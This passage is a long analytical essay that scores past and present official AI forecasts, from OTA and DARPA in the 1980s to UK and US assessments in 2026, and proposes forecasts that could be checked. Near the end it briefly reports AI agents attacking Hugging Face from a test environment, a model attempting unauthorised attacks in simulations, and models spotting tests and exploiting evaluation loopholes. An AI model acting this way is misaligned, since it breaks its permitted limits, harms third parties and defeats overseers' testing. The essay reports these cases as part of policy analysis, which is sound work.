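Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months at the same price, which makes them about 100 times faster in ten years. A program searching through ten options at each step can then look only two steps further ahead. An expert system could apply 100 times as many rules, but at the $1,000 per rule that Pentagon advisers quoted, going from 2,000 rules to 200,000 would raise the cost of writing them from $2 million to $200 million. For a neural network, the work of training is roughly:

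training work = k × W × E

Here W is the number of weights, E is the number of examples and k is a constant. A computer 100 times faster can train a network with ten times as many weights on ten times as many examples in the same time, without anyone writing rules. Someone still has to collect the examples, which was difficult in 1985, when little text and few pictures were in digital form.

The assumption that useful AI programs depended on hand-written knowledge led to good short-term advice but poor long-term foresight. For about ten years after 1985, writing knowledge by hand was the main way to build such programs. An assessor who understood how slowly people wrote rules could correctly predict that machines would not soon understand stories or drive across open country. But that reasoning covered the limits of only one method. OTA recognised those limits but gave Congress little idea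 of where better methods might come from.

The assumption was wrong for vision and language, but it held for chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with hundreds of specially designed chips and a method of judging positions that people had largely written and tuned by hand. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, so a fast search with some human knowledge was enough. The assumption also doesn't explain the inflated forecasts of robot sales, which mostly failed because factories didn't buy machines that already worked.

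### The exception: DARPA's neural-network study

In October 1987, while Strategic Computing was still running, another DARPA office began a national review of neural networks. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's resulting *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) is the main official exception to the neglect of learning. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who commissioned it, thought neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. According to *Military Funding*, an essay hosted by Swarthmore College, Lupo also announced that "The future of machine intelligence is not AI", presumably meaning hand-written AI.

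DARPA had largely abandoned neural networks years earlier because of a problem with the perceptron, an early network with a single layer of units. Each unit responds when the weighted total of its inputs passes a threshold. If the four combinations of two on-or-off inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the unit in effect divides the square with a straight line and responds only on one side. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT pointed out that such a network cannot learn to respond only when exactly one of its two inputs is on, because those two cases are at opposite corners and no straight line can separate them from the other two. Adding a second layer solves the problem, but a practical way to train several layers became widely known only in 1986, which makes OTA's omission in 1985 easier to forgive.

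The study's director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, had worked on neural networks since about 1960. Many of the panel members were leading supporters of the technology, and some worked for companies that sold it, so they had an interest in a favourable verdict. But the steering committee included three former directors of DARPA, and the panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky. The physicist Richard Feynman asked them what use neural networks were, how they knew, and how well other techniques could do the same job.

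Researchers described 77 applications, but the panels found only four in use. One assessed loan applications, and another monitored a production line for fluorescent bulbs. A more impressive program recognised about 2,500 handwritten Japanese characters with more than 92 per cent accuracy, although at 92 per cent it would get about 40 characters wrong on a page of 500.

The clearest argument for learning used the example of a machine that looks for a cat in a backyard. With conventional methods, engineers analyse pictures of cats and write a procedure for recognising them, then have to start again if the customer wants to find a mouse. With a neural network, they can train it on pictures of mice instead. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory warned that this might not save labour, because nobody knew how long a large network would take to train.

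The table grades the study's main forecasts. "Connections" are the links between units, each with its own weight.

| Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Useful simulators built from several signal-processing chips will appear in a few years | A research institute in Berkeley had one by 1990 | Correct |
| In five or six years, hardware will handle about ten billion connections, at a trillion a second | Enough memory existed by 1994; the speed came in about 1999, a date error of +5 | Partly correct |
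| Neural networks will find a niche and are highly unlikely to replace rule-based programs or databases | They replaced rules in most of AI after 2012, but not databases | Partly correct |
| Neural networks will be the next major advance in computing (Lupo's view) | They were a major advance, but the web and smartphones came first | Partly correct |
| Gallium arsenide chips will be practical for neural networks within five years | Builders stayed with silicon | Wrong |
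| At their "full potential", networks can do vision, speech and robotics without special software for each | "Full potential" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
| A balanced development programme will prevent major hardware bottlenecks | DARPA did not fund one on the proposed scale | Unscoreable |
| Without better hardware, the field will drift back into "the wilderness" | Researchers got faster ordinary computers anyway | Unscoreable |

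Of the eight forecasts, one was correct, three were partly correct, one was wrong and three could not be scored. This record is no better than OTA's, although Widrow's team had chosen the right method. Their greatest success was recognising that one kind of program might handle many different tasks. But their list covered sight, sound, robot control and similar problems, and left out conversation and translation.

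They also underestimated ordinary computers. The study put the human brain at about 10¹⁶ connections a second and called this clearly beyond anything people could reconstruct or model. The best experimental simulator it listed was expected to reach 120 million. Closing that gap takes about 26 doublings, or 39 years at 18 months each, so a simple extrapolation would have given about 2027. The largest supercomputer passed that speed in 2013, partly because governments were also buying bigger machines. The extrapolation would have shown that the hardware was decades away rather than permanently out of reach, though it could not have predicted what the machines would be able to do.

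### Who paid and who would gain

The assessments' sponsors had very different interests. The table counts only forecasts that could be scored, and for OTA only those about technology.

| Assessment | Sponsor's position | Who would gain from the likely verdict | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill | A funder weighing a costly request | The research council, if it wanted to refuse | 3 of 16 |
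| OTA, 1984 and 1985 | An office serving both parties | Nobody in particular | 2 of 20 |
| Fifth Generation | A ministry seeking prestige in research and a stronger industry | The ministry, researchers and computer makers | 5 of 16 |
| Strategic Computing | An agency selling a programme | DARPA and its contractors | 6 of 17 |

The two sponsors with a programme to promote had the highest shares of wrong forecasts, at about a third each, compared with a tenth for OTA. This fits the idea that selling a programme leads to optimism, but the comparison isn't fair because the sponsors made different kinds of forecasts. OTA mostly said that things would not happen soon, which is usually right, while DARPA had to say what it would build and by when. Part of the difference therefore reflects how much each sponsor risked being wrong.

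Sponsors' interests also affected how clearly they wrote. Four of OTA's 24 technology forecasts were too vague to score, but none of DARPA's 17 were. OTA served both parties, so it had good reason to hedge with words like "may". DARPA had to be more definite because it was asking for $600 million.

Competition for grants can also inflate promises. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, recalled that researchers who had failed to deliver on their first promises to DARPA felt they couldn't offer less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". If that was common, a programme manager who asked the researchers for realistic dates would have started from exaggerated ones. But DARPA's own vision researchers objected when Clinton Kelly made the land vehicle's targets harder, so applicants weren't always the more optimistic side.

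Several other assessments also don't fit a simple explanation based on self-interest. Japan's Delphi respondents had little to gain from any particular date, but most of their AI forecasts in the sample were still too early. Cooper sponsored the Defense Science Board's review, yet its members warned that nobody knew how to give his machines the abilities they needed. The neural-network study sought money for its own field but predicted only a niche for it. Widrow thought exaggerated claims were damaging the field's reputation, so he also had a selfish reason to be cautious.

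OTA's neutrality did not protect it from the optimism of the people who supplied its figures. It was careful about language processing and computer vision, but it also passed on inflated forecasts from market-research firms and investment analysts, whose customers wanted to hear about growth.

The council that commissioned Lighthill's report may well have wanted a reason to refuse funding, yet most of his pessimistic forecasts were correct. A sponsor's motive is a good reason to check an assessment carefully, but it is not evidence that the assessment is wrong.

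Caution can also be risky for an official body. In Issues in Science and Technology, Alic writes that the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an American research agency, became so conservative that senior officials stopped trusting it well before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The government then gave the space programme to a new agency, NASA, which absorbed the old one.

### OTA's board and its closure

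OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, which kept the office from serving only one of them, because a study that plainly favoured either side would have offended half the board. The office therefore set out risks, benefits and choices, and Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan* describes members of Congress on opposite sides of an issue using the same report to support their arguments. This balance helped OTA voice its doubts about Strategic Computing while enthusiasm for AI was high, but it also made reports easy to ignore, because a legislator could agree with an entire report and still do nothing.

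The board did not prevent accusations of bias. In 1980 Donald Lambro, a conservative journalist, wrote that OTA's studies were often shoddy, duplicated other agencies' work and dealt too often with subjects that Senator Edward Kennedy and other liberals cared about. Congress's own auditors had found in 1977 that OTA made "significant contributions", but their review came out too early to address his criticisms. OTA then angered supporters of President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles by reporting that the system would be enormously expensive and might not protect the country.

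Those reports can't fully explain the closure, because the office survived for years after them. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. House Republicans called OTA wasteful and hostile to their party, and Congress stopped its funding. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to The Black Vault's *OTA Reports, 1985*. The accuracy of its AI forecasts seems to have played no part in the decision. The board's even split could keep either party from controlling the office, but a majority in Congress could still abolish it.

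The closure also removed the organisation best placed to learn from the forecasts. Many of them were for the 1990s or later, so OTA closed before anyone could properly check them.

### Who checked afterwards

Officials have a reason to forecast carefully if they expect someone to compare the forecast with the outcome. Nobody seems to have planned such a comparison for most of these assessments. Garvey quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money."

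DARPA commissioned an outside history of Strategic Computing in 1992 but was uneasy about the result. In the preface to their book, Roland and Shiman describe years of argument over who would control the findings. The second contract required approval before publication. Howard Frank, the new head of the office paying for the work, then decided to cancel the project because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. He changed his mind, then withdrew the money after all, and Roland finished the book without it. Roland did not think DARPA was covering anything up, but he and Shiman got more and better documents from former employees' attics and garages than from the agency.

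Garvey goes too far in complaining that nobody held the Western programmes, including Alvey, to account as they did Japan's. Britain's National Audit Office examined Alvey in *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988). Guy and several colleagues published a longer review, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), for the trade department and the research council, which had both helped to pay for the programme. But auditors can establish whether a programme spent its money well without examining whether the committee behind it was right about Japan.

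Checking forecasts later would probably improve them only if the forecasters knew about the check in advance and somebody else did the scoring. The reviews of Japan's Delphi surveys came from inside the programme and were generous, so they gave respondents little reason to become more careful.

### When a verdict changes the outcome

An official assessment can help cause what it predicts. Lighthill forecast that the research he labelled "bridge" work would lose prestige and then money, and he was reporting to the council that funded it. The Alvey Committee predicted that the number of British AI researchers would double, and its own programme paid for many of the new jobs. The accuracy of such forecasts is therefore weak evidence of how well Lighthill or the committee could predict the technology.

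The same thing happened with hardware. The machine at Los Alamos that met DARPA's target of 1,000 processors came from Thinking Machines, which DARPA had supported. Federal agencies and defence contractors bought 90 per cent of the company's parallel computers, according to Alic. DARPA correctly forecast that engineers could build such a machine, but meeting the target did not show that there was wider demand for one.

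Funding one approach can also hide mistakes by drawing researchers away from the alternatives. OTA expected Strategic Computing to raise federal spending on AI and related hardware from about $30 million a year to $120 million. American universities were producing only about 30 new PhDs a year in the three AI subfields closest to commercial use, and half of them went into industry. Arno Penzias, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, warned that a crash effort in one area would pull talented people out of others. If most of the money supports hand-written rules, few researchers are left to find out whether another method works better. Something similar had already happened to neural networks. After Minsky and Papert criticized them, a lack of money made it harder to show that networks with several layers could do what single-layer networks could not.

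The neural-network study's warning about "the wilderness" was partly a request for money. DARPA considered spending $390 million over eight years, according to *Military Funding*. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that the agency was about to announce a two-year "seed grant" programme instead. Neural networks did go out of fashion again in the late 1990s, but researchers kept working on them, and the chips that later made large networks practical came from the computer-game market. The study was right that better hardware was essential but overestimated how much that hardware depended on DARPA.

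A scorer can allow for this by deciding, before looking at the outcome, which forecasts the assessor or sponsor could have influenced, and should then report the results with and without them. Forecasts about the number of grants or the prestige of a field clearly belong in that group, while forecasts about whether a machine can read handwriting mostly don't. For Lighthill, the second result excludes his claims that bridge research would lose support and that AI would break up. His record changes from seven correct, six partly correct and three wrong to seven, five and two, so his influence on funding hardly affects the result.

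A second check is to look at places where the verdict had little effect. Lighthill's report may have slowed British work on robots, but general-purpose robots also disappointed in the United States, where the research effort was much larger. His pessimism about robots therefore did not come true merely because Britain stopped paying. The scorer should score a conditional forecast, such as the one about a balanced hardware programme, only if someone met its condition.

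A government assessment can quickly change how many people work on a problem, but even generous funding cannot guarantee that they will find the ideas they need on schedule. Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project were both well funded, and neither produced a machine that could hold an ordinary conversation. Neural network research, which had much less support for most of the period, eventually led to one.

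### What so few cases can prove

There are only about a dozen major assessments to compare, and their sponsors and methods were not assigned at random. DARPA's forecasts differed from OTA's in purpose, subject and wording, so a simple comparison of their accuracy cannot show how much each difference mattered.

An explanation can also easily fit a small number of cases by accident. Suppose there are eight assessments, four good and four bad, and a historian looks for a feature that only the good ones share. There are 70 ways to choose four assessments from eight, so a feature that belongs to four of them at random has a 1 in 70 chance of matching the good ones exactly. But a historian can easily think of 20 unrelated features to try, and the chance that at least one of them matches is 1 − (69/70)²⁰, or about 25 per cent.

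Some of the same people were also involved in several of these cases. Cooper ran DARPA when it launched Strategic Computing, sponsored the Defense Science Board's review and advised the neural-network study. David Waltz, whose article OTA relied on in 1985, sat on one of that study's panels. A mistake shared by a few well-connected people could therefore appear in several documents and look like independent agreement.

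Comparisons within a single organisation are more useful because they keep at least the sponsor the same. OTA's technology forecasts were much better than the market forecasts it repeated, which suggests that the source of a figure mattered more than the neutrality of the office publishing it. DARPA had to justify all its milestones to the same Congress, but it did better on speech, where programs already learned from recordings, than on vision, where they relied on stored descriptions of objects. This supports the explanation based on assumptions over the one based on incentives, but only weakly, because recognising a spoken word may be easier than recognising a ditch.

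## What the record implies for official AI assessments now

In the 1980s officials had few standard tests of what AI programs could do, so they relied mostly on specialists' opinions. Governments now test new models themselves and can compare results over several years. This has made their descriptions of current AI much better, but most of their forecasts are still too vague to check for accuracy.

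### Five assessments since 2016

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a White House report from the National Science and Technology Council. A subcommittee of federal agencies, set up that May, finished it by October, drawing on five public workshops and 161 written responses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used a method closer to OTA's. More than 30 writers had full control of the text, and experts from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts. The UK government owns the copyright and shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

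The UK government also funds the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is based on tests rather than opinions. The institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report's aim as cutting through "hype and misinformation".

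The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for British policymakers. It updates a set of five scenarios from 2023. To create the original set, officials and more than 70 experts picked five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They threw out the implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 because they were diverse and informative, not because they were likely.

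The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has taken over part of OTA's role. For *A Framework to Assess U.S. Competitiveness and Inform Policy Options* (2026), its staff searched the literature and interviewed, surveyed and met with experts. They produced a method for comparing countries but did not judge which is ahead.

| Assessment | Main claim about the future | Date | Probability | Resolution rule |
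|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council | Human-level general AI is very unlikely within 20 years | October 2036 | In words only | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | Progress could slow, continue or accelerate | 2030 | None | None |
| AI Security Institute | Mainly measures existing models | – | – | – |
| Government Office for Science | Five possible futures | 2030 | Left out on purpose | None |
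| GAO | None; it offers a method | – | – | – |

### The 2016 forecast, ten years on

White House officials wrote in 2016 that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". They defined it as a system whose behaviour looks at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. A covering letter called such a system very unlikely within 20 years. The two statements therefore count as one forecast, which runs until October 2036.

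The forecast is still undecided on its stated definition. A single model can now answer specialist questions in many fields and prove important new theorems, which no program could do in 2016. But the definition requires the full range of cognitive tasks, and Bengio and colleagues found that leading models still had trouble counting objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long jobs. Someone who accepts "most tasks" instead could reasonably call the forecast wrong already. Even on the stated definition, "very unlikely" now looks far too confident with ten years left.

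The forecast that human-level AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 was too confident in 2016 as well, judging by the evidence officials cited. In one survey, half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50 per cent chance by 2040. If "very unlikely" means less than 10 per cent, those researchers could have agreed with the forecast only by putting more than 40 percentage points on the four years between 2036 and 2040. A footnote also acknowledged that experts' expected dates ranged from 2030 to centuries away, which is too wide a range for the "consensus" that the main text described.

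In 2016, officials reasoned partly from the methods of the day. Each use of AI seemed to need its own techniques, so they thought it infeasible to generalise from any one use. That was a fair description of the field at the time, but Google researchers published the design behind modern language models eight months after the officials' assessment. Lighthill had made a similar mistake about speech.

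The same officials also asked researchers what signs would show that general AI was getting closer, which was much more useful. The answers included a robot that does housework as well as a person, a single method that replaces several, and a program that can apply its skill at one kind of translation to another kind, or to writing Russian poetry. By about 2023, language models had met the last two. Anyone who checked the list that year had good reason to move the forecast to an earlier date.

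Early readers disagreed about the report's tone. MIRI, a research institute worried about advanced AI, called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because officials had recommended research on long-term risks. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage comparing AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He suspected that officials knew the comparison was too modest and wanted to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence about their motives, but he was right that the comparison understated AI's promise.

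A 2016 forecast with a specific number and a near deadline was badly wrong. White House officials, citing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), expected more than 600,000 drones to be registered for commercial use by August 2017. Commercial UAV News puts the 2017 figure at 110,604, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 5.4.

The 600,000 figure may have changed meaning before it reached the White House. State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast* gives it as a forecast of commercial drone *sales* in 2016. Dronelife (2019) explains that the FAA switched the following year to counting drones in operation, and its figure for 2020 fell from 2.7 million to 327,000. OTA had similar trouble when it repeated other people's robot and market forecasts.

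The table grades the main claims. "Undecided" means that a claim's deadline has not passed, or that it had no deadline and the evidence is still coming in.

| Source | Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | General AI is at least decades away | Models are general but uneven | Undecided |
| White House, 2016 | Machines will match or beat people at more and more tasks | They did | Correct |
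| White House, 2016 | The private sector will be the main engine of progress | It was | Correct |
| White House, 2016 | Over 600,000 commercial drones by August 2017 | About 110,000 | Wrong |
| White House, 2016 | Automation will hurt lower-wage jobs most | Early signs of harm include writing, a white-collar job | Undecided |
| Bengio and colleagues | Progress to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate | "Could" fits any outcome | Unscoreable |
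| Government Office for Science | AI will likely be more autonomous by 2030 | It already is | Correct |
| Government Office for Science | Only US or Chinese laboratories can achieve human-level AI within five years | The period ends in 2031 | Undecided |

The three correct claims were safe ones. The last of them would have been true after almost any improvement.

### Trends and scores

The best new evidence comes from repeated tests. METR, an American non-profit group, estimates the longest software task that a leading model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Government Office for Science reports that this rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, so:

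doubling time = 23 months ÷ log₂(720 ÷ 4) ≈ 3.1 months

Yet the same document also gives a doubling time of about seven months, from studies published in 2025. At that rate, 4 minutes would have grown to about 39 minutes by February 2026. A trend fitted to two end points is crude, and the first point may have been unusually low. By the end of 2030, a seven-month doubling time would give tasks of nearly two working years, while the faster rate implied by the two end points would give more than 2,000.

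The second number is not credible, and sounding reasonable does not make the first much safer. Unlike OTA, officials now have a measured trend in what AI can do, at least in software work, but they still have to guess how long the trend will last and whether it applies to other jobs. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's result does not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work.

Forecasting tournaments produce scores, which official reports nearly always lack. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, organisers write the rule for resolving a question before anybody answers, forecasters give probabilities, and the site scores them afterwards. White House officials suggested such tournaments in 2016, including prediction markets, where people stand to gain money by being right. They wanted to collect judgements often enough to see experts' opinions change over time.

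A government could use a tournament to get probabilities on hundreds of questions quite cheaply. But a good record on questions settled within months is weak evidence of how well anyone would forecast the state of AI in 2035. Bengio and colleagues have made a start by including capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate.

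Some forecasters already check their own work. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's yearly review, Benaich (2026) makes predictions and later grades them. His announcement mentions three successes and no failures, which is a good reason to have someone else do the grading. The FAA has also improved since 2016. In its forecast for 2024–2044, it compared the previous year's forecast of about 1.75 million recreational drones in 2023 with the actual figure. AI assessments could easily include a similar comparison.

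### Problems left over from the 1980s

Officials still get much of their information from the companies they are assessing. The Government Office for Science cites Anthropic's announcement as evidence that AI crossed a critical threshold for misuse in 2025. It also cites Anthropic's data on how programmers use its tools. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the work of Bengio and colleagues, who warn that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves. The companies know the most about their models, so officials have good reason to use their information. But OTA's experience with robot makers and market analysts suggests treating the companies' figures with care, especially figures about growth.

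The assessments also share people and material. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. Bengio and colleagues use those scenarios. Hobbs also advised the Government Office for Science, which worked with the AI Security Institute. That institute helps to run the secretariat for Bengio's team. A minister should not count the three documents as independent opinions when they all describe progress as slowing, continuing or accelerating.

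Rivalry between countries also still motivates official assessments. GAO introduces its framework by describing a "global AI race", in which countries that fall behind lose money and influence. Its method is better than the Commerce Department's 1994 questionnaire because analysts must choose the outcomes and indicators before they analyse the data. But they can choose any they like, so two teams could rank the same countries differently.

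Slow publication does more damage than it used to. OTA's 1985 study was still a decent guide to AI when it came out, although much of its evidence was more than a year old. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* took from 2023 to April 2025 to appear. Even at the slower doubling time, the length of the tasks that models could complete would have at least quadrupled between the end of 2023 and publication.

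Bengio and colleagues were much quicker. Their February 2026 report used evidence published before December 2025. They wrote that existing systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from inside a supposedly secure test environment. The attack does not clearly meet that definition, since nobody has shown that OpenAI had no way to regain control. But a minister who read the report's reassurance in August would have wanted to know about the attack.

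Shorter, more frequent updates help, and the AI Security Institute now publishes individual results between reports. In September 2026 it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models.

### New official evaluators

Governments are also creating more assessors. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). US officials have begun to assess some models before public release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to test it.

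Hiscott and colleagues report that after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent similar incidents. An independent investigation would make officials less dependent on what developers choose to tell them.

Secrecy could reduce the benefit. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but did not release it. There may be good security reasons for hiding the details of a test for dangerous abilities, but officials could still give their forecasts to an auditor and publish the accuracy scores later. Otherwise people outside government will not be able to tell how accurate the evaluators are.

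### One sentence rewritten

The Government Office for Science expects that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously". This is true and nearly useless, because any improvement at all would satisfy it. A version that somebody could score might read:

> There is a 75 per cent probability that, by 31 December 2029, an AI model on general sale will complete at least 16 of 20 software tasks without human help, where each task would take an experienced programmer at least 160 hours. The AI Security Institute will run the test on tasks that developers have not seen, and a panel chosen by the Royal Society will announce the result by 31 March 2030. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void.

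The 75 per cent is only an example, and the office would need to supply its own number. The threshold of 160 hours, about a month of work, comes from the office's scenarios. In the scenario where progress slows, AI does software tasks that take a person days, and where progress continues, it does tasks that take a person a month or longer. The result would therefore help ministers judge which scenario was closer to events, and they could watch the probability change each year before the deadline.

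The institute should not announce the result alone, because it helped to write the scenarios. The rule about unseen tasks matters because a model may do well on problems that appeared in its training data. Even with unseen tasks, the test could mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in evaluations, so the panel would need to inspect the finished software as well as count passes.

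This forecast covers only software. The original sentence also covers a broader range of professional tasks, which need a separate forecast with its own test.

### The case against exact forecasts

The Government Office for Science deliberately left out probabilities. It argues that some uncertainty is too deep to settle by collecting data or calculating odds, and that scenarios help officials ask whether a policy would work in several futures. An assessment can do this well without predicting anything. A minister deciding how to protect hospitals from cyberattacks may learn more from working through a bad case than from being told it has a 20 per cent chance.

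The scenarios assume no new action by the British government because they are meant to help ministers choose what to do. An ordinary forecast would have to predict that choice. Conditional forecasts, which give separate probabilities for acting and not acting, partly solve this problem, but nobody can score the forecast for the option that ministers reject.

False precision is also a serious risk. The drone forecast looked authoritative because it included a number and a month, but it was more than five times too high. A committee's "70 per cent" can easily look just as authoritative, even if its members' private estimates ranged from 30 to 95. Publishing the full range would help. Strict forecasts may also draw attention towards what is easy to count, such as success on software tasks, and away from things that are harder to measure but may matter just as much, such as growing human dependence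 on AI.

These are good reasons not to turn every official judgement into a percentage, but weaker reasons to give no probabilities at all, because the people who use the scenarios have to judge likelihood anyway. When Britain's health department adapted the five scenarios, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only the three with the most capable AI. This was probably sensible, but the department set aside the two slower scenarios without anyone stating how likely they were.

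The office is right that its five scenarios overlap, so a forecaster could not give each one a probability and later decide which had come true. The three levels of AI capability behind the scenarios overlap much less. Officials could leave the scenarios as they are, define the three levels by tests, estimate the probability of each level every year, and in 2030 publish how accurate their estimates were.
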